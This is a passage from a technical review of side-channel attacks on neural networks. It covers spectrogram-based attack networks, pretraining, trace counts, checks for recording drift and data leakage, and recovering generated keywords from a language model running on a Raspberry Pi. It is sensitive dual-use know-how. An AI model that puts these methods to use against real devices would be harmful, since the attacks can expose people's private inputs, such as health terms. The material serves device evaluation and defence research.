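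Transformers can work well on long traces of ciphers. In *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, Gammell and Roy (2026) changed only the input and output layers of a standard transformer and trained it on complete traces from three public collections. The model predicted all 16 target bytes at once. On the ASCAD version with varying keys, it identified one byte correctly from a single trace 99.97% of the time, compared with a published 95.94% for GPAM. Training took at most 3.34 hours and used less than 10 gigabytes of GPU memory. Gammell and Roy caution that the methods they compared received different amounts of tuning and computing time.

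Transformers succeeded on ciphers but brought no gain in ScaAR, perhaps because ScaAR had too little data. The two ASCAD versions have 50,000 and 200,000 profiling traces. But each ASCAD trace also has 16 exact byte values as labels, while a ScaAR trace has one label out of ten, and the ASCAD traces are much shorter, at 100,000 and 250,000 samples. Either of these differences could also explain the result.

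### Turning a trace into a picture

The Fourier transform measures how strongly each frequency is present in a signal, but applied to a whole trace it doesn't show when. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) cuts the trace into short, usually overlapping windows and transforms each one separately. In the notation of *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025), with a window function $w$ that moves $H$ samples at a time, the result for window $m$ and frequency $f$ is

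$$X(m,f)=\sum_n w(n-mH)\,x(n)\,e^{-j2\pi fn},\qquad S(m,f)=|X(m,f)|^2$$

The values $S(m,f)$ form a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Longer windows separate nearby frequencies better but locate them less precisely in time. At 500 million samples per second, a window of 1,000 samples lasts 2 microseconds and separates frequencies about 0.5 megahertz apart.

Squaring the magnitude discards the exact timing of each wave, which helps with small shifts. Take a wave that repeats every four samples and starts at three different moments:

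| Samples | Filter (1, 0, −1, 0) | Filter (0, 1, 0, −1) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| −1, 0, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

A single filter gives 2, 0 or −2 for the same wave, depending on when the wave starts, but the squared outputs of two filters a quarter period apart always add up to 4. The STFT does this calculation for every frequency, while a network trained on the raw trace has to learn suitable pairs of filters. The spectrogram makes some of the information in the trace easier to use, but adds no new information.

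Side-channel researchers have turned traces into images before. *Encoding Power Traces as Images for Efficient Side-Channel Analysis* (2020) tested several ways to do this when most convolutional attack networks read the one-dimensional trace. *What's Your NIC Whispering?* (2026), a study of signals from network cards, notes that the conversion is practical because recordings of different lengths can all become images of the same size.

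Alhalawani and colleagues shrank each spectrogram to 256 × 256 pixels, which reduced 11.25 million samples to 65,536 values. A pixel covers about 88 microseconds, or some 130,000 clock cycles, so the picture can't show individual multiplications. It was still enough to tell 50 keywords apart:

| Attack network | Input | Weights | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pretrained on photographs | Spectrogram | 11.2 million | 97.2% |
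| Small convolutional network | Raw trace | 0.19 million | 6.6% |
| Deep convolutional network | Raw trace | 6.7 million | 6.1% |
| One-dimensional ResNet | Raw trace | 11.3 million | 6.0% |
| Large fully connected network | Raw trace | 1.16 billion | 5.3% |

The raw-trace networks did learn something, since their accuracy of 5% or 6% on about 18,000 test traces is too far above the 2% expected from random guessing to be luck. Their five best guesses included the right word about 30% of the time, roughly five times as often as the best guess did. A network that narrowed the 50 words down to about 17 and then chose at random would get the same figures. A coarse feature, such as overall signal strength or the time of recording, could divide the words into groups like this, but Alhalawani and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

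### How much the pretraining helped

Alhalawani and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, replaced its final layer, and continued training it on their own spectrograms. Filters that respond to edges and textures in photographs can also respond to lines and patches in a spectrogram, so the network needs fewer traces than one that starts from random weights.

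They chose this combination after a pilot with 30 of the words, where guessing gives 3.3%.

| Attack network | Input | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNet-18 | Spectrogram, 256 × 256 | 98.3% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | Spectrogram, 224 × 224 | 97.7% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | Spectrogram, 256 × 256 | 67.6% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18 | Wavelet picture, 224 × 224 | 53.7% |
| Residual network trained from scratch | Wavelet picture, original size | 23.9% |
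| Residual network trained from scratch | Spectrogram, 256 × 256 | 22.2% |
| Two pretrained vision transformers | Spectrogram, 224 × 224 | 7.3% each |

The wavelet images use long windows for low frequencies and short ones for high frequencies, which should make brief events clearer. However, they gave worse results than the spectrograms with every pretrained convolutional network that Alhalawani and colleagues tried on both inputs at the same size.

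The pilot shows that the spectrogram isn't responsible for the whole jump from 6% to 97%. All the raw-trace networks started from random weights, and without pretraining the best spectrogram result was only 22%. Pretraining seems to have contributed most of the improvement, but the comparison isn't clean because the network that Alhalawani and colleagues trained from scratch also had a different design from the pretrained ones. They don't report a result for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

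Some of the differences may also come from unstable training. ResNet-50 lost 30 percentage points when the picture became slightly larger, while ResNet-18 hardly changed. Repeating each experiment with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

The vision transformers failed despite pretraining. If the pilot kept all the traces for its 30 words, the transformers had about 50,000 for training, roughly as many as Gammell and Roy had for the smaller ASCAD version. A shortage of traces therefore does not fully explain the failure. A convolutional network from the same pretraining project as one of the failed transformers reached 97.4%, which suggests that convolution suits these spectrograms better.

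*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) uses a model pretrained on synthetic tables to classify events from a few labelled traces. The model can't use raw traces because the same event may occur at different times, so the method first extracts a table of features from each trace.

### Why raw traces worked in one study and not the other

Zhuoran Liu and Lejla Batina worked on both ScaAR and the keyword study, but neither study tests its method on the other's traces.

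Trace length alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because some of ScaAR's traces had tens of millions of samples. However, Liu and colleagues don't give the length for each dataset, so their best results may come from shorter traces. A shortage of data doesn't seem to be the reason either, because the keyword study had about 1,700 training traces per label, compared with about 900 in ScaAR's smaller datasets, although it also had five times as many labels.

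The form of the leakage may matter more. Alhalawani and colleagues hid one tile of the spectrogram at a time and remeasured the accuracy. The important tiles were in the middle third of the recording and below 150 megahertz, where hiding just one could reduce accuracy to almost zero. Such leakage is easy to see in a spectrogram but may be hard to find in a raw trace. However, their t-test also found differences between keywords at individual samples, which a network trained on raw traces should be able to use. The keyword traces also had far fewer samples per clock cycle than ScaAR's, so they lacked much of the fine detail.

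The raw-trace networks may also have received less than the full signal. Alhalawani and colleagues don't state the input length, but the size of their fully connected networks gives a clue. With 11.25 million inputs, networks of 577 million and 1.16 billion weights would have about 51 and 103 neurons in the first layer, which are unusual sizes. With a tenth of the samples, they would have about 512 and 1,024, which are standard. Keeping one sample in ten would lose or distort everything above 25 megahertz, including most of the range the spectrogram network relied on. This is only an inference, but if it is correct, the comparison is much less informative about raw traces.

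A few experiments could answer this question. Testers could train ScaAR's network on the keyword traces, apply the spectrogram method to ScaAR's traces, train a ResNet-18 from scratch on spectrograms, and train a raw-trace network on only the middle third of each trace at the full sampling rate. Until someone runs these experiments, a device tester should try both raw traces and spectrograms, because Alhalawani and colleagues would have concluded that their device leaked very little if they had stopped after the raw-trace networks.

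A trace can still count as raw after it is converted to a spectrogram, because the main principle behind raw traces is that nobody has to choose the time points that leak. The STFT treats every part of the trace the same way and requires no knowledge of the victim network. The keyword study does depart from that principle, because Alhalawani and colleagues used a trigger to isolate the one calculation they wanted to examine.

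### How many traces to record

Alhalawani and colleagues repeated the training with fewer traces and used the same test set each time.

| Traces per keyword | Traces for all 50 keywords | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 66.1% |
| 250 | 12,500 | 89.0% |
| 500 | 25,000 | 93.8% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 96.4% |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 97.2% |

The largest number probably includes validation traces, because the main split left only about 1,700 per keyword for training. The first few hundred traces provide most of the benefit. Going from 100 to 250 per keyword removes two thirds of the errors, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 removes less than a quarter.

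These figures come from repeated runs of one prompt per keyword, and traces of different pictures are harder to classify. ScaAR reached 70% accuracy on digits with 5,000 traces, or about 500 per class, compared with 93.8% for the same number per keyword. The devices and attack networks also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of varied inputs. Still, a tester who records varied inputs should plan for more traces than this table suggests.

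### Recognising failed training

A low accuracy can mean that the device doesn't leak or that the training went wrong. Training accuracy alone is a poor guide. In Zhou and Standaert's tests, it was similar whether the traces were completely aligned or one alignment step was missing, but the attack needed about 20 times as many traces when the step was missing. Cross-entropy and accuracy can also give conflicting results. On one ASCAD version, Lu and colleagues saw validation cross-entropy rise, normally a sign of overfitting, while validation accuracy kept improving and the attack succeeded.

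| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High training accuracy, validation accuracy at chance | The network has memorised individual traces | More traces, a smaller network, or pretrained weights |
| Training and validation accuracy both at chance, with cross-entropy stuck near the logarithm of the number of labels (3.9 for 50) | The network finds no usable pattern, or the learning rate is wrong | A spectrogram, other training settings, or an easier label to check that the set-up works |
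| Very different networks all stop at the same accuracy, slightly above chance | They share one coarse feature, which may have nothing to do with the secret | Check which labels the networks confuse and when each trace was recorded |
| Accuracy collapses after a small shift of the test traces | The network relies on exact positions | Random shifts during training, more pooling, or better alignment |
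| Validation cross-entropy rises while validation accuracy improves | The network is too confident when it is wrong | Choose the version to keep by validation accuracy, and don't rely on its probabilities |
| A minor change of settings costs tens of percentage points | Unstable training | Repeat with several random starting points and report the spread |
| Training runs out of GPU memory | The first layers produce too many values | Smaller batches, a larger stride, or a spectrogram |

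## Checking what an attack accuracy proves

A high attack accuracy can mean that the traces leak the attribute, or that something else in the experiment reveals it. Liu and colleagues report image results for eight combinations of device, victim network and dataset. All three datasets have ten classes, so guessing is right about 10% of the time.

| Device | Victim network | Dataset | Victim's own accuracy | Attack accuracy, input label | Attack accuracy, output label |
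|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | Five-layer MLP | MNIST | 84.2% | 45.6% | 44.9% |
| FPGA | Five-layer MLP | CIFAR-10 | 54.3% | 54.7% | 41.0% |
| FPGA | CNN3 | MNIST | 98.8% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| FPGA | LeNet5 | MNIST | 86.4% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | MNIST | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 89.4% | 92.7% |
| FPGA | SqueezeNet | ImageNet-10 | 58.1% | 64.5% | – |
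| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | 72.4% | 96.3% | – |

An MLP has only fully connected layers, and CNN3 is a plain convolutional network. ImageNet-10 contains ImageNet photographs from ten classes similar to CIFAR-10's.

A more accurate victim doesn't always lead to higher attack accuracy. CNN3 classifies digits more accurately than the other three victims, but ResNet18 leaks more about the digits. Attack accuracy also depends on how a tool turns the network into a circuit. In *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) used the same type of board, CIFAR-10 pictures and a four-layer attack network. They compiled the victim with FINN, an open-source tool that generates a separate circuit for each network. Their victim classified 89.03% of the pictures correctly, not far below ResNet18, but the attack network reached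 only 40.07% on raw traces.

### How much is luck

Each test uses a limited number of traces, so a different selection of test pictures would give a slightly different accuracy. With true accuracy $p$ and $n$ independent test traces, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of measured accuracies fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. With 1,000 test traces, that margin is 2.5 percentage points either way at 80% accuracy, 1.2 points at 96.3% and 3.1 points at 45.6%. Every accuracy in the table is therefore far above what guessing would give.

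Comparing two accuracies is less certain because both vary. Aligning the traces raised the accuracy on the FINN circuit from 40.07% to 43.80%, a gain of 3.7 points, but two separate tests with 1,000 traces each could differ by up to 4.3 points by chance. If both attack networks classify the same pictures, it is better to count only the pictures that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If the second network were right on 60 of 83 such pictures, that would be strong evidence of an improvement, but 218 of 399 would not be.

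The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of test pictures. It can't measure how much the accuracy would change with a remounted probe, another copy of the device, or a different random seed for training.

### Splitting by input, session and device

Recording one trace per picture automatically keeps the training and test pictures separate. Liu and colleagues recorded 10,000 traces each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is consistent with one trace per picture because both test sets have 10,000 pictures.

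The count for ImageNet-10 is harder to explain, because they report 13,000 traces from the validation set, while the standard ImageNet validation set has only 50 pictures per category, or 500 for ten categories. Perhaps each of their ten classes combines many categories, or the pictures came from the larger ImageNet training set, which has up to 1,300 per category. If they ran each of 500 pictures 26 times, a random split of the traces would put almost every test picture into the attack network's training data as well, and the 64.5% accuracy would partly measure how well the network recognises individual pictures. However, they say they recorded one trace per image, which makes this less likely.

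The next check is to train and test on traces from different recording sessions. Remounting the probe between sessions slightly changes its distance and angle, which changes the strength and mixture of the signals it picks up. Liu and colleagues trained an attack network on traces of CNN3 processing digits, and it reached 84.4% accuracy. They then remounted the equipment, recorded new traces from the same board, and got 80.0% without retraining. If both tests had 1,000 traces, luck could explain a difference of about 3.3 points, so the 4.4-point loss is probably real but small. This is good evidence that the attack network doesn't depend on one exact probe position.

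The cross-session result still comes from one remounting with one victim network. The main table also gives 80.0% for the same board, network and dataset. This may be a coincidence, or the table may contain the cross-session result. It is also unclear whether the pictures in the second session were new to the attack network. If the session covered all 10,000 pictures, nine out of ten had already appeared in profiling.

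A clean cross-session test uses only unseen pictures and runs them in a new random order, because some drift repeats between sessions. For example, a device that starts cold warms up in much the same way each time, so two sessions with the same picture order can share the same false clue.

The hardest split takes the training and test data from different devices. In the phone scenario that motivates ScaAR, the attacker profiles one phone and attacks another, but Liu and colleagues report no test on a second device. Even two units of the same product differ electrically. In *s-MDM*, Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026) attribute severe accuracy losses on unseen hardware to differences in circuit board wiring, manufacturing variation in the chips and changes in measurement noise. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), which studies eavesdropping through a phone's camera, cites earlier work for the claim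 that same-device tests can overestimate accuracy tenfold.

Differences between devices seem to hinder electromagnetic attacks more than power attacks. *EM-X-DL* (2020) measured the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the leakage divided by the variance of the noise, while adding more devices to a set of AES traces. The ratio stayed fairly high for power but dropped sharply for electromagnetic signals. The electromagnetic attack still reached more than 90% accuracy across devices with several remedies, including a search for the best measuring point on each new target.

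Profiling on several devices is the most direct remedy, because the attack network then has to rely on features that the devices share. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* describes a network that was trained on one device and failed on a second. A similar network trained on 10,000 traces from each of four devices was 99.9% accurate on an unseen device. The review also covers fine-tuning, in which the attacker continues the training with a few traces from the target. Those traces need labels, which an attacker can't easily get from a locked phone.

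All these successes concern ciphers, where a label stands for an exact value. The class of a photograph may affect the signal much less than the differences between two boards do, so the cipher results don't show how well ScaAR would work on a second device. A manufacturer can find out with a handful of units by training the attack network on several, choosing its settings on another, and keeping the last one for the final test.

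Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues tested a more drastic change by building four circuits for the same victim network with the same weights, using different parts of the FPGA for storage and arithmetic. When attack networks trained on one circuit were tested on the others, their accuracy mostly fell to about 10%. The best transfer, between two circuits with the same kind of arithmetic unit, was about 15%, which is too far above 10% to be luck but of little use to an attacker. These circuits differ much more than two copies of a product do, but the result does mean that an attacker needs the same compiled version of the victim network as well as the same weights.

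### False labels and the recording clock

Mistakes in the software can also produce a high accuracy. To check for them, the experimenter gives every picture a random label before any processing, then trains and tests as usual. With nothing real to learn, the attack network should be right about 10% of the time, give or take two percentage points with 1,000 test traces. A higher score means the network is getting the labels some other way, perhaps because copies of the same trace are in both the training and test sets.

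However, this test can't detect drift. Random labels are unrelated to recording time, so the accuracy falls to 10% even if the original result came entirely from the order in which the experimenter recorded the classes.

Even slight drift can reveal the class when each class is recorded in one block. Suppose an experimenter records 1,000 pictures of each of ten classes in turn, and the average signal rises over the whole recording by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Neighbouring classes then differ by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to see in a single sample. But averaging a million samples with independent noise reduces the noise to 0.001 standard deviations, so the attack network can tell neighbouring blocks apart almost perfectly. Long raw traces therefore help the network find weak drift in the same way that they help it find weak leakage.

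Scaling every trace to the same average and spread removes the simplest kind of drift, but it doesn't help if the probe moves sideways and picks up more of one circuit and less of another. Mixing the classes while recording protects against both. Bhasin and colleagues did this for their t-test by alternating between fixed and random inputs.

The experimenter can check a finished recording using only the labels and recording times. For each test trace, they find the training trace recorded closest to it in time and predict the same class. With blocks of 1,000 and a random split, this rule is right more than 99% of the time. With classes in random order, it is right about 10% of the time, and slow drift can't reveal the label. A score well below 10% is also a warning, because it suggests that the classes follow a fixed rotation. Anyone can repeat the check if a study publishes its labels and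 recording times.

A second check tests whether an attack network can detect the drift. The experimenter takes a recording with mixed classes, divides it into ten equal periods and trains the network to predict which period each trace came from. If the network succeeds, the traces contain information about when they were recorded, which would have revealed the classes if the experimenter had recorded them in blocks.

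Liu and colleagues don't state the recording order or how they divided their traces into training and test sets, and they report neither of these checks. The standard CIFAR-10 and MNIST test files already have their classes mixed, so anyone who runs the pictures in file order avoids blocks. Blocks are more likely with ImageNet, whose photographs are often stored in one folder per category.

Their group's earlier digit experiment, on the same type of board, gives better evidence about drift. Horváth and colleagues tested on the last 10% of the MNIST test pictures, where each digit occurs between 76 and 127 times. If they recorded the pictures in that order, the digits were mixed throughout. The attack's errors are also evidence against drift. If they had recorded the digits in numerical order and the attack network relied on time, most errors would confuse neighbours such as 4 and 5. Only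 25 of the 114 errors do, and random errors would give about 23. The most common errors include confusing 3 with 5 and 5 with 8, which have similar shapes.

### When the attack beats its victim

In four rows of the table, the attack network predicts the true class more often than the victim does. The gap is at most two percentage points in two of these rows, about six for SqueezeNet, and almost 24 for LeNet5 on the Raspberry Pi.

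An attack can legitimately be more accurate than its victim by using details that leak from the early layers and that the later layers discard. It can also correct the victim's systematic mistakes. Suppose the victim gives a typical dog 90% for "dog", but gives a typical cat 49% for "dog" and 48% for "cat", so it answers "dog" in both cases. If the scores affect the trace, the attack network can learn that a narrow lead for "dog" usually means a cat.

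The gap on the Raspberry Pi would require the attack network to correctly name most of the pictures that the victim gets wrong. The victim misclassifies 27.6% of the pictures and the attack network only 3.7%. Even if the victim also gets wrong every picture that the attack network misclassifies, the attack network must be right on at least 23.9 of those 27.6 percentage points, or 87% of the victim's mistakes. For SqueezeNet, the same calculation gives only 15%.

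The results for the other victims make the attack accuracy look even stranger. ResNet18 is a much larger network than LeNet5, takes the pixels directly as input, and reaches 94.1% on CIFAR-10, whose standard training set has 50,000 images. The attack network scored 96.3% after training on at most 9,000 noisy traces. Those traces came from a device running a full operating system and were recorded with an oscilloscope whose memory couldn't hold a complete trace.

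There may be an innocent explanation. Liu and colleagues trained the FPGA and Raspberry Pi victims with different software, and don't say which version of LeNet5 scored 72.4%. The version on the Raspberry Pi may have been more accurate, although it would be remarkable if it matched ResNet18. An ordinary processor also performs fewer calculations at once than an accelerator, so each one may stand out more clearly in the trace. That could explain a good result on the Raspberry Pi, but not how an attack network could learn to classify the pictures better than ResNet18 from so few examples.

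An experimenter can test the result without new measurements by running the 10,000 pictures through LeNet5 in software, saving the intermediate values, and training a classifier on them with the same 9,000 examples. These values are free of noise, so they should be easier to learn from than the traces. If the classifier reaches about 96%, the published result is plausible. If several well-tuned classifiers reach only 75%, the attack network probably used other information, and the recording order is the first thing to check.

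The experimenter should also report attack accuracy separately for pictures that the victim network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. An attack that uses leakage from the network's calculations should normally be less accurate on the misclassified pictures, while one that uses a clue from the time of recording should be equally accurate on both groups.

The 96.3% may still be correct. But until someone runs such checks, it is the least reliable figure in the table to build on, even though it is the highest. The FPGA results don't depend on it.

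### What an untrained victim can show

The attack on CNN3 failed when the victim's weights were still random. Liu and colleagues conclude that the leakage comes from the network's calculations rather than from the transfer of the picture to the accelerator. The device transfers the picture whether or not the weights are trained, so an attack that relied on the transfer should still have worked.

The same reasoning applies to drift. If the experimenters had recorded the digits in blocks, the device would have warmed up and the probe would have shifted with the untrained network too, and the attack network could have used those changes to identify the digits. Its failure on the untrained network's traces is therefore evidence against a recording-order artefact, provided that they recorded both sets of traces in the same way. This evidence covers CNN3 on the FPGA, not the Raspberry Pi.

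But the attack may have failed too completely on the control. An untrained convolution still multiplies every pixel by a weight, and a black pixel gives zero whatever the weight. The digit 1 usually has less ink than the digit 8, so it should produce fewer non-zero products. Liu and colleagues had already seen a clear difference between an all-zero image and ordinary ones on this accelerator. Some information about the digit should therefore reach the trace even with random weights.

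Perhaps trained weights amplify the differences between digits, while random weights produce similar activity for all of them. Rounding to low-precision numbers might also remove most of the variation between the untrained network's intermediate values. In both cases the control would be valid, and the leakage would depend on what the victim network has learned.

The attack network might also have failed to train. *It's Not Just a Phase* (Karayalçin, Krček and Picek, 2025) studied networks that attack masked ciphers and learn in sudden steps after long periods without progress. On one dataset, an early improvement ended around the 40th pass through the training data, and the next began around the 70th. An experimenter who stops training during such a plateau may conclude that there is nothing more to find.

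Liu and colleagues give no accuracy for this control. With 1,000 test traces, an accuracy of 10% would mean no detectable leakage, whereas 15% would mean that some remained. The control would be more convincing if they reported the accuracy for several sets of random weights and also tested an easy label, such as whether a picture has much or little ink, to confirm that the measurement and the training work. If the attack network can predict the amount of ink but not the digit, the failure is evidence about the victim. If it can predict neither, the experimenter should first look for a fault in the set-up.

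### Where the attack network looks

Grad-CAM is a method for finding the parts of an input that influence a network's decision. It starts from the outputs $A_k(t)$ of a convolutional layer, where $k$ is the filter and $t$ is the position along the trace. For a class with score $s_c$, it calculates how much the score would rise if each output increased slightly, and averages this over the $T$ positions to get one weight per filter:

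$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(t)},\qquad G_c(t)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(t)\Big)$$

A high value of $G_c(t)$ marks a position that supports the class. Suppose one filter has outputs 0, 4 and 1 at three positions and a weight of 0.5, while another has outputs 3, 0 and 1 and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sums are −0.6, 2.0 and 0.3. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, which gives 0, 2.0 and 0.3, so the second position supports the class most. Each position in a deep layer of the attack network summarises a long stretch of the trace, so Grad-CAM can locate a layer of the victim network more easily than it can locate a single multiplication.

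Liu and colleagues applied it to one correctly classified trace of CNN3 processing a digit. The attack network relied mainly on the part of the trace that corresponds to the first convolution. Their t-test had also found a clear difference near that part, and they take this agreement as further confirmation of the attack.

Leakage from the first convolution makes sense because that layer works directly on the pixels, before the victim discards any information, so an attack that exploits it could be more accurate than the victim. However, the t-test used LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, a different victim network and different pictures from the other analysis. Together, the two analyses suggest that first convolutions often leak on this accelerator, but they don't confirm each other on the same traces. Leakage from this layer also makes the failed control more puzzling, because an untrained first convolution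 handles the same pixels.

Drift can also make the first convolution stand out. If the probe moves closer and the whole signal becomes 1% stronger, a sample with an average of 100 rises by 1, while a sample with an average of 2 rises by only 0.02. The change is easiest to detect where the signal is strongest, which may well be during a busy convolution. An attack network that relies on signal strength would then use samples from the first convolution because of drift rather than the layer's computation.

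Karayalçin and colleagues point out that a successful attack network shows that exploitable leakage exists, but not which leakage it uses or how. An evaluator can therefore tell the manufacturer little beyond pass or fail. The researchers changed values inside the attack network and checked whether its predictions changed as expected, which goes further than highlighting parts of the input. This let them recover the random masks that protected a cipher.

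A simpler version would work for attribute labels. The experimenter takes a trace of a dog and replaces the first convolution with the same stretch from a trace of a cat. If the prediction usually changes to "cat", and swapping other stretches of equal length rarely has this effect, the attack network depends on the first convolution. Both traces should come from nearly the same time, so that drift isn't mistaken for an effect of the picture. The experimenter should repeat the swap with many pairs, including traces that the attack network misclassifies, and check that the joins alone don't change the prediction.

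### From accuracy to harm

Even a genuine accuracy doesn't directly show how much an attacker learns about a person. An average over ten equally common classes can hide large differences between them. In the digit experiment by Horváth and colleagues, the attack network had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, but it recognised 98% of the ones and only 79% of the nines.

For a single attribute, the attacker wants to know how likely a positive reading is to be right. This depends on the prevalence $\pi$ (how common the attribute is), the sensitivity $s$ (the share of true cases that the attack network detects) and the false-positive rate $f$ (the share of other cases that it wrongly flags):

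$$P(\text{attribute}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

The rare disease in the discussion of labels had a prevalence of 1%, and the test for it had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. With these numbers, the formula gives 8%, the same as the count of patients. In the next table, the sensitivity stays at 90% while the prevalence and the false-positive rate vary.

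| Prevalence | 10% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

For rare attributes, the false-positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity. In the digit experiment, the attack network misclassified 8 of the 924 other digits as nines, a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. If only 1% of the digits were nines, about 48% of its positive readings would be correct, even though it misses a fifth of the nines.

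A positive reading that is right 8% of the time can still be useful to an attacker. It narrows 1,000 patients down to 108, including nine of the ten who are ill, so an attacker with another source of information has far fewer people to check. If the attacker records several scans of one patient and the errors are independent, a second positive reading raises the probability that the patient is ill from 8% to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. In practice the errors may not be independent, because whatever caused a false positive in one scan could recur in the next.

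Demonstrating this kind of harm, or ruling it out, requires more test traces than measuring overall accuracy. If an attack network produces no false positives on 1,000 traces without the attribute, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, with a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, about a quarter of its positive readings would be wrong. The traces without the attribute should also resemble what the device processes in normal use, because a network that can distinguish tumour scans from unrelated photographs may still flag most healthy scans.

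## Recovering generated words from a language model

The image classifiers tested as victims so far chose one of ten classes for each picture, whereas a language model chooses every token of its answer from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. An attacker targeting a language model gets a new signal for each token but has far more possibilities to tell apart.

### How the model picks a token

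A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill. It then generates the rest of its answer in decode steps. Each step is one pass through all the layers, and the new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. At step $t$ the layers condense the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$. The last layer, called the LM head, multiplies it by a matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

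$$z_t = W h_t$$

Each entry of $z_t$ is the score of one token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which the program uses to pick a token.

Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the output matrix are (1, 0.5) for "flu", (0.2, 0.2) for "the" and (−1, 1) for "cat". The dot products of the hidden state with these rows are the tokens' scores, 2.5, 0.6 and −1. Applying softmax to the scores gives "flu" a probability of about 85%.

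Alhalawani and colleagues attacked LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. For every token, its LM head multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix, which takes about 263 million multiplications. The matrix is the same at every step, so apart from noise, differences between the signals of two tokens come from the hidden state. Each number in the hidden state is multiplied by 128,256 weights, whereas each pixel fed into the 200-neuron layer discussed under correlation attacks is multiplied by 200. The matrix multiplication also has the same size and order every time, and it took 22.5 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5.

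The oscilloscope took only one sample for about every 23 multiplications, which is too coarse for a correlation attack on individual products. An attacker might otherwise try to recover the hidden state this way, since LLaMA's weights are public.

A generated token can leak at two points. The LM head processes a hidden state that makes the token likely, and once the program has picked the token, the next forward pass takes it as input. If the program samples from the probabilities, the LM head's signal can reveal only which tokens were likely, but the next pass depends on the token that was picked.

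### Counting tokens and telling two apart

Liu and colleagues made the first attempt to recover generated words in 2025, in a pilot at the end of their work on ScaAR. They ran Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, on a Raspberry Pi 5. Longer answers produced longer traces, so an observer could learn the number of tokens from the length of the trace.

*Kraken* reports measurements of LLaMA-3.2-1B running on a desktop graphics processor. An antenna at a distance from the chip picked up one block of activity for each generated token, and the first block was longer than the rest. The blocks were visible even though the processor was handling 32 inputs at once. Counting them can distinguish a one-word answer from a long explanation, but the count reveals little else by itself.

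In the pilot's other experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the prompt constant and compared answers that began with "H", the first piece of "Happiness", to answers that began with "Sad", the first piece of "Sadness". A t-test on the pass that takes this first token as input found differences beyond the usual threshold of 4.5. They don't state how many traces they compared, and in a long trace some samples cross that threshold by chance. They didn't train an attack network to identify the token. The pilot therefore suggests that different tokens produce different signals, but it doesn't show that an attacker could recover a token from them.

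Software attacks had more success with tokens at this stage. *I Know What You Said* (2025) exploits the first operation of each pass, in which the model looks up the current token in a table. Another program on the same processor can use the cache, a small fast memory that programs share, to infer which entry the model fetched. The method must handle false and missing readings, and the attacker must run code on the victim's machine, whereas an attacker with a probe only has to be near it.

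### Fifty keywords in one sentence

For the 2026 keyword study, Alhalawani and colleagues chose 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". They used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to reply with only "hello" and the keyword, so the keyword was the second token of every reply. In total, they recorded 120,750 traces of the multiplication in the LM head, with the processor's clock fixed at 1,500 MHz.

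The spectrogram network had an accuracy of 97.2%, and its top five predictions included the correct keyword for all but about nine of the 18,113 test traces.

However, this accuracy measures how well the network recognises 50 repeated computations, because the same prompt produces exactly the same hidden state every time. The 2,415 traces of "cancer" differ only in noise, background activity and small changes in the measurement. Recognising the computation from a single trace is an achievement on a processor running a full operating system, but it doesn't show that the network would recognise "cancer" in another sentence.

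To see how much the sentence matters, Alhalawani and colleagues calculated hidden states for the 50 keywords in 17 different prompts. They compared the states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

| Keyword | Prompt | Average similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
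| Same | Different | 0.82 | 35° |
| Different | Same | 0.71 | 45° |
| Different | Different | 0.60 | 53° |

Changing the keyword rotates the hidden state by 45 degrees on average, slightly more than the 35 degrees from changing the prompt. This comparison uses exact hidden states, and Alhalawani and colleagues don't report how well an attack network trained on some prompts performs on traces from another.

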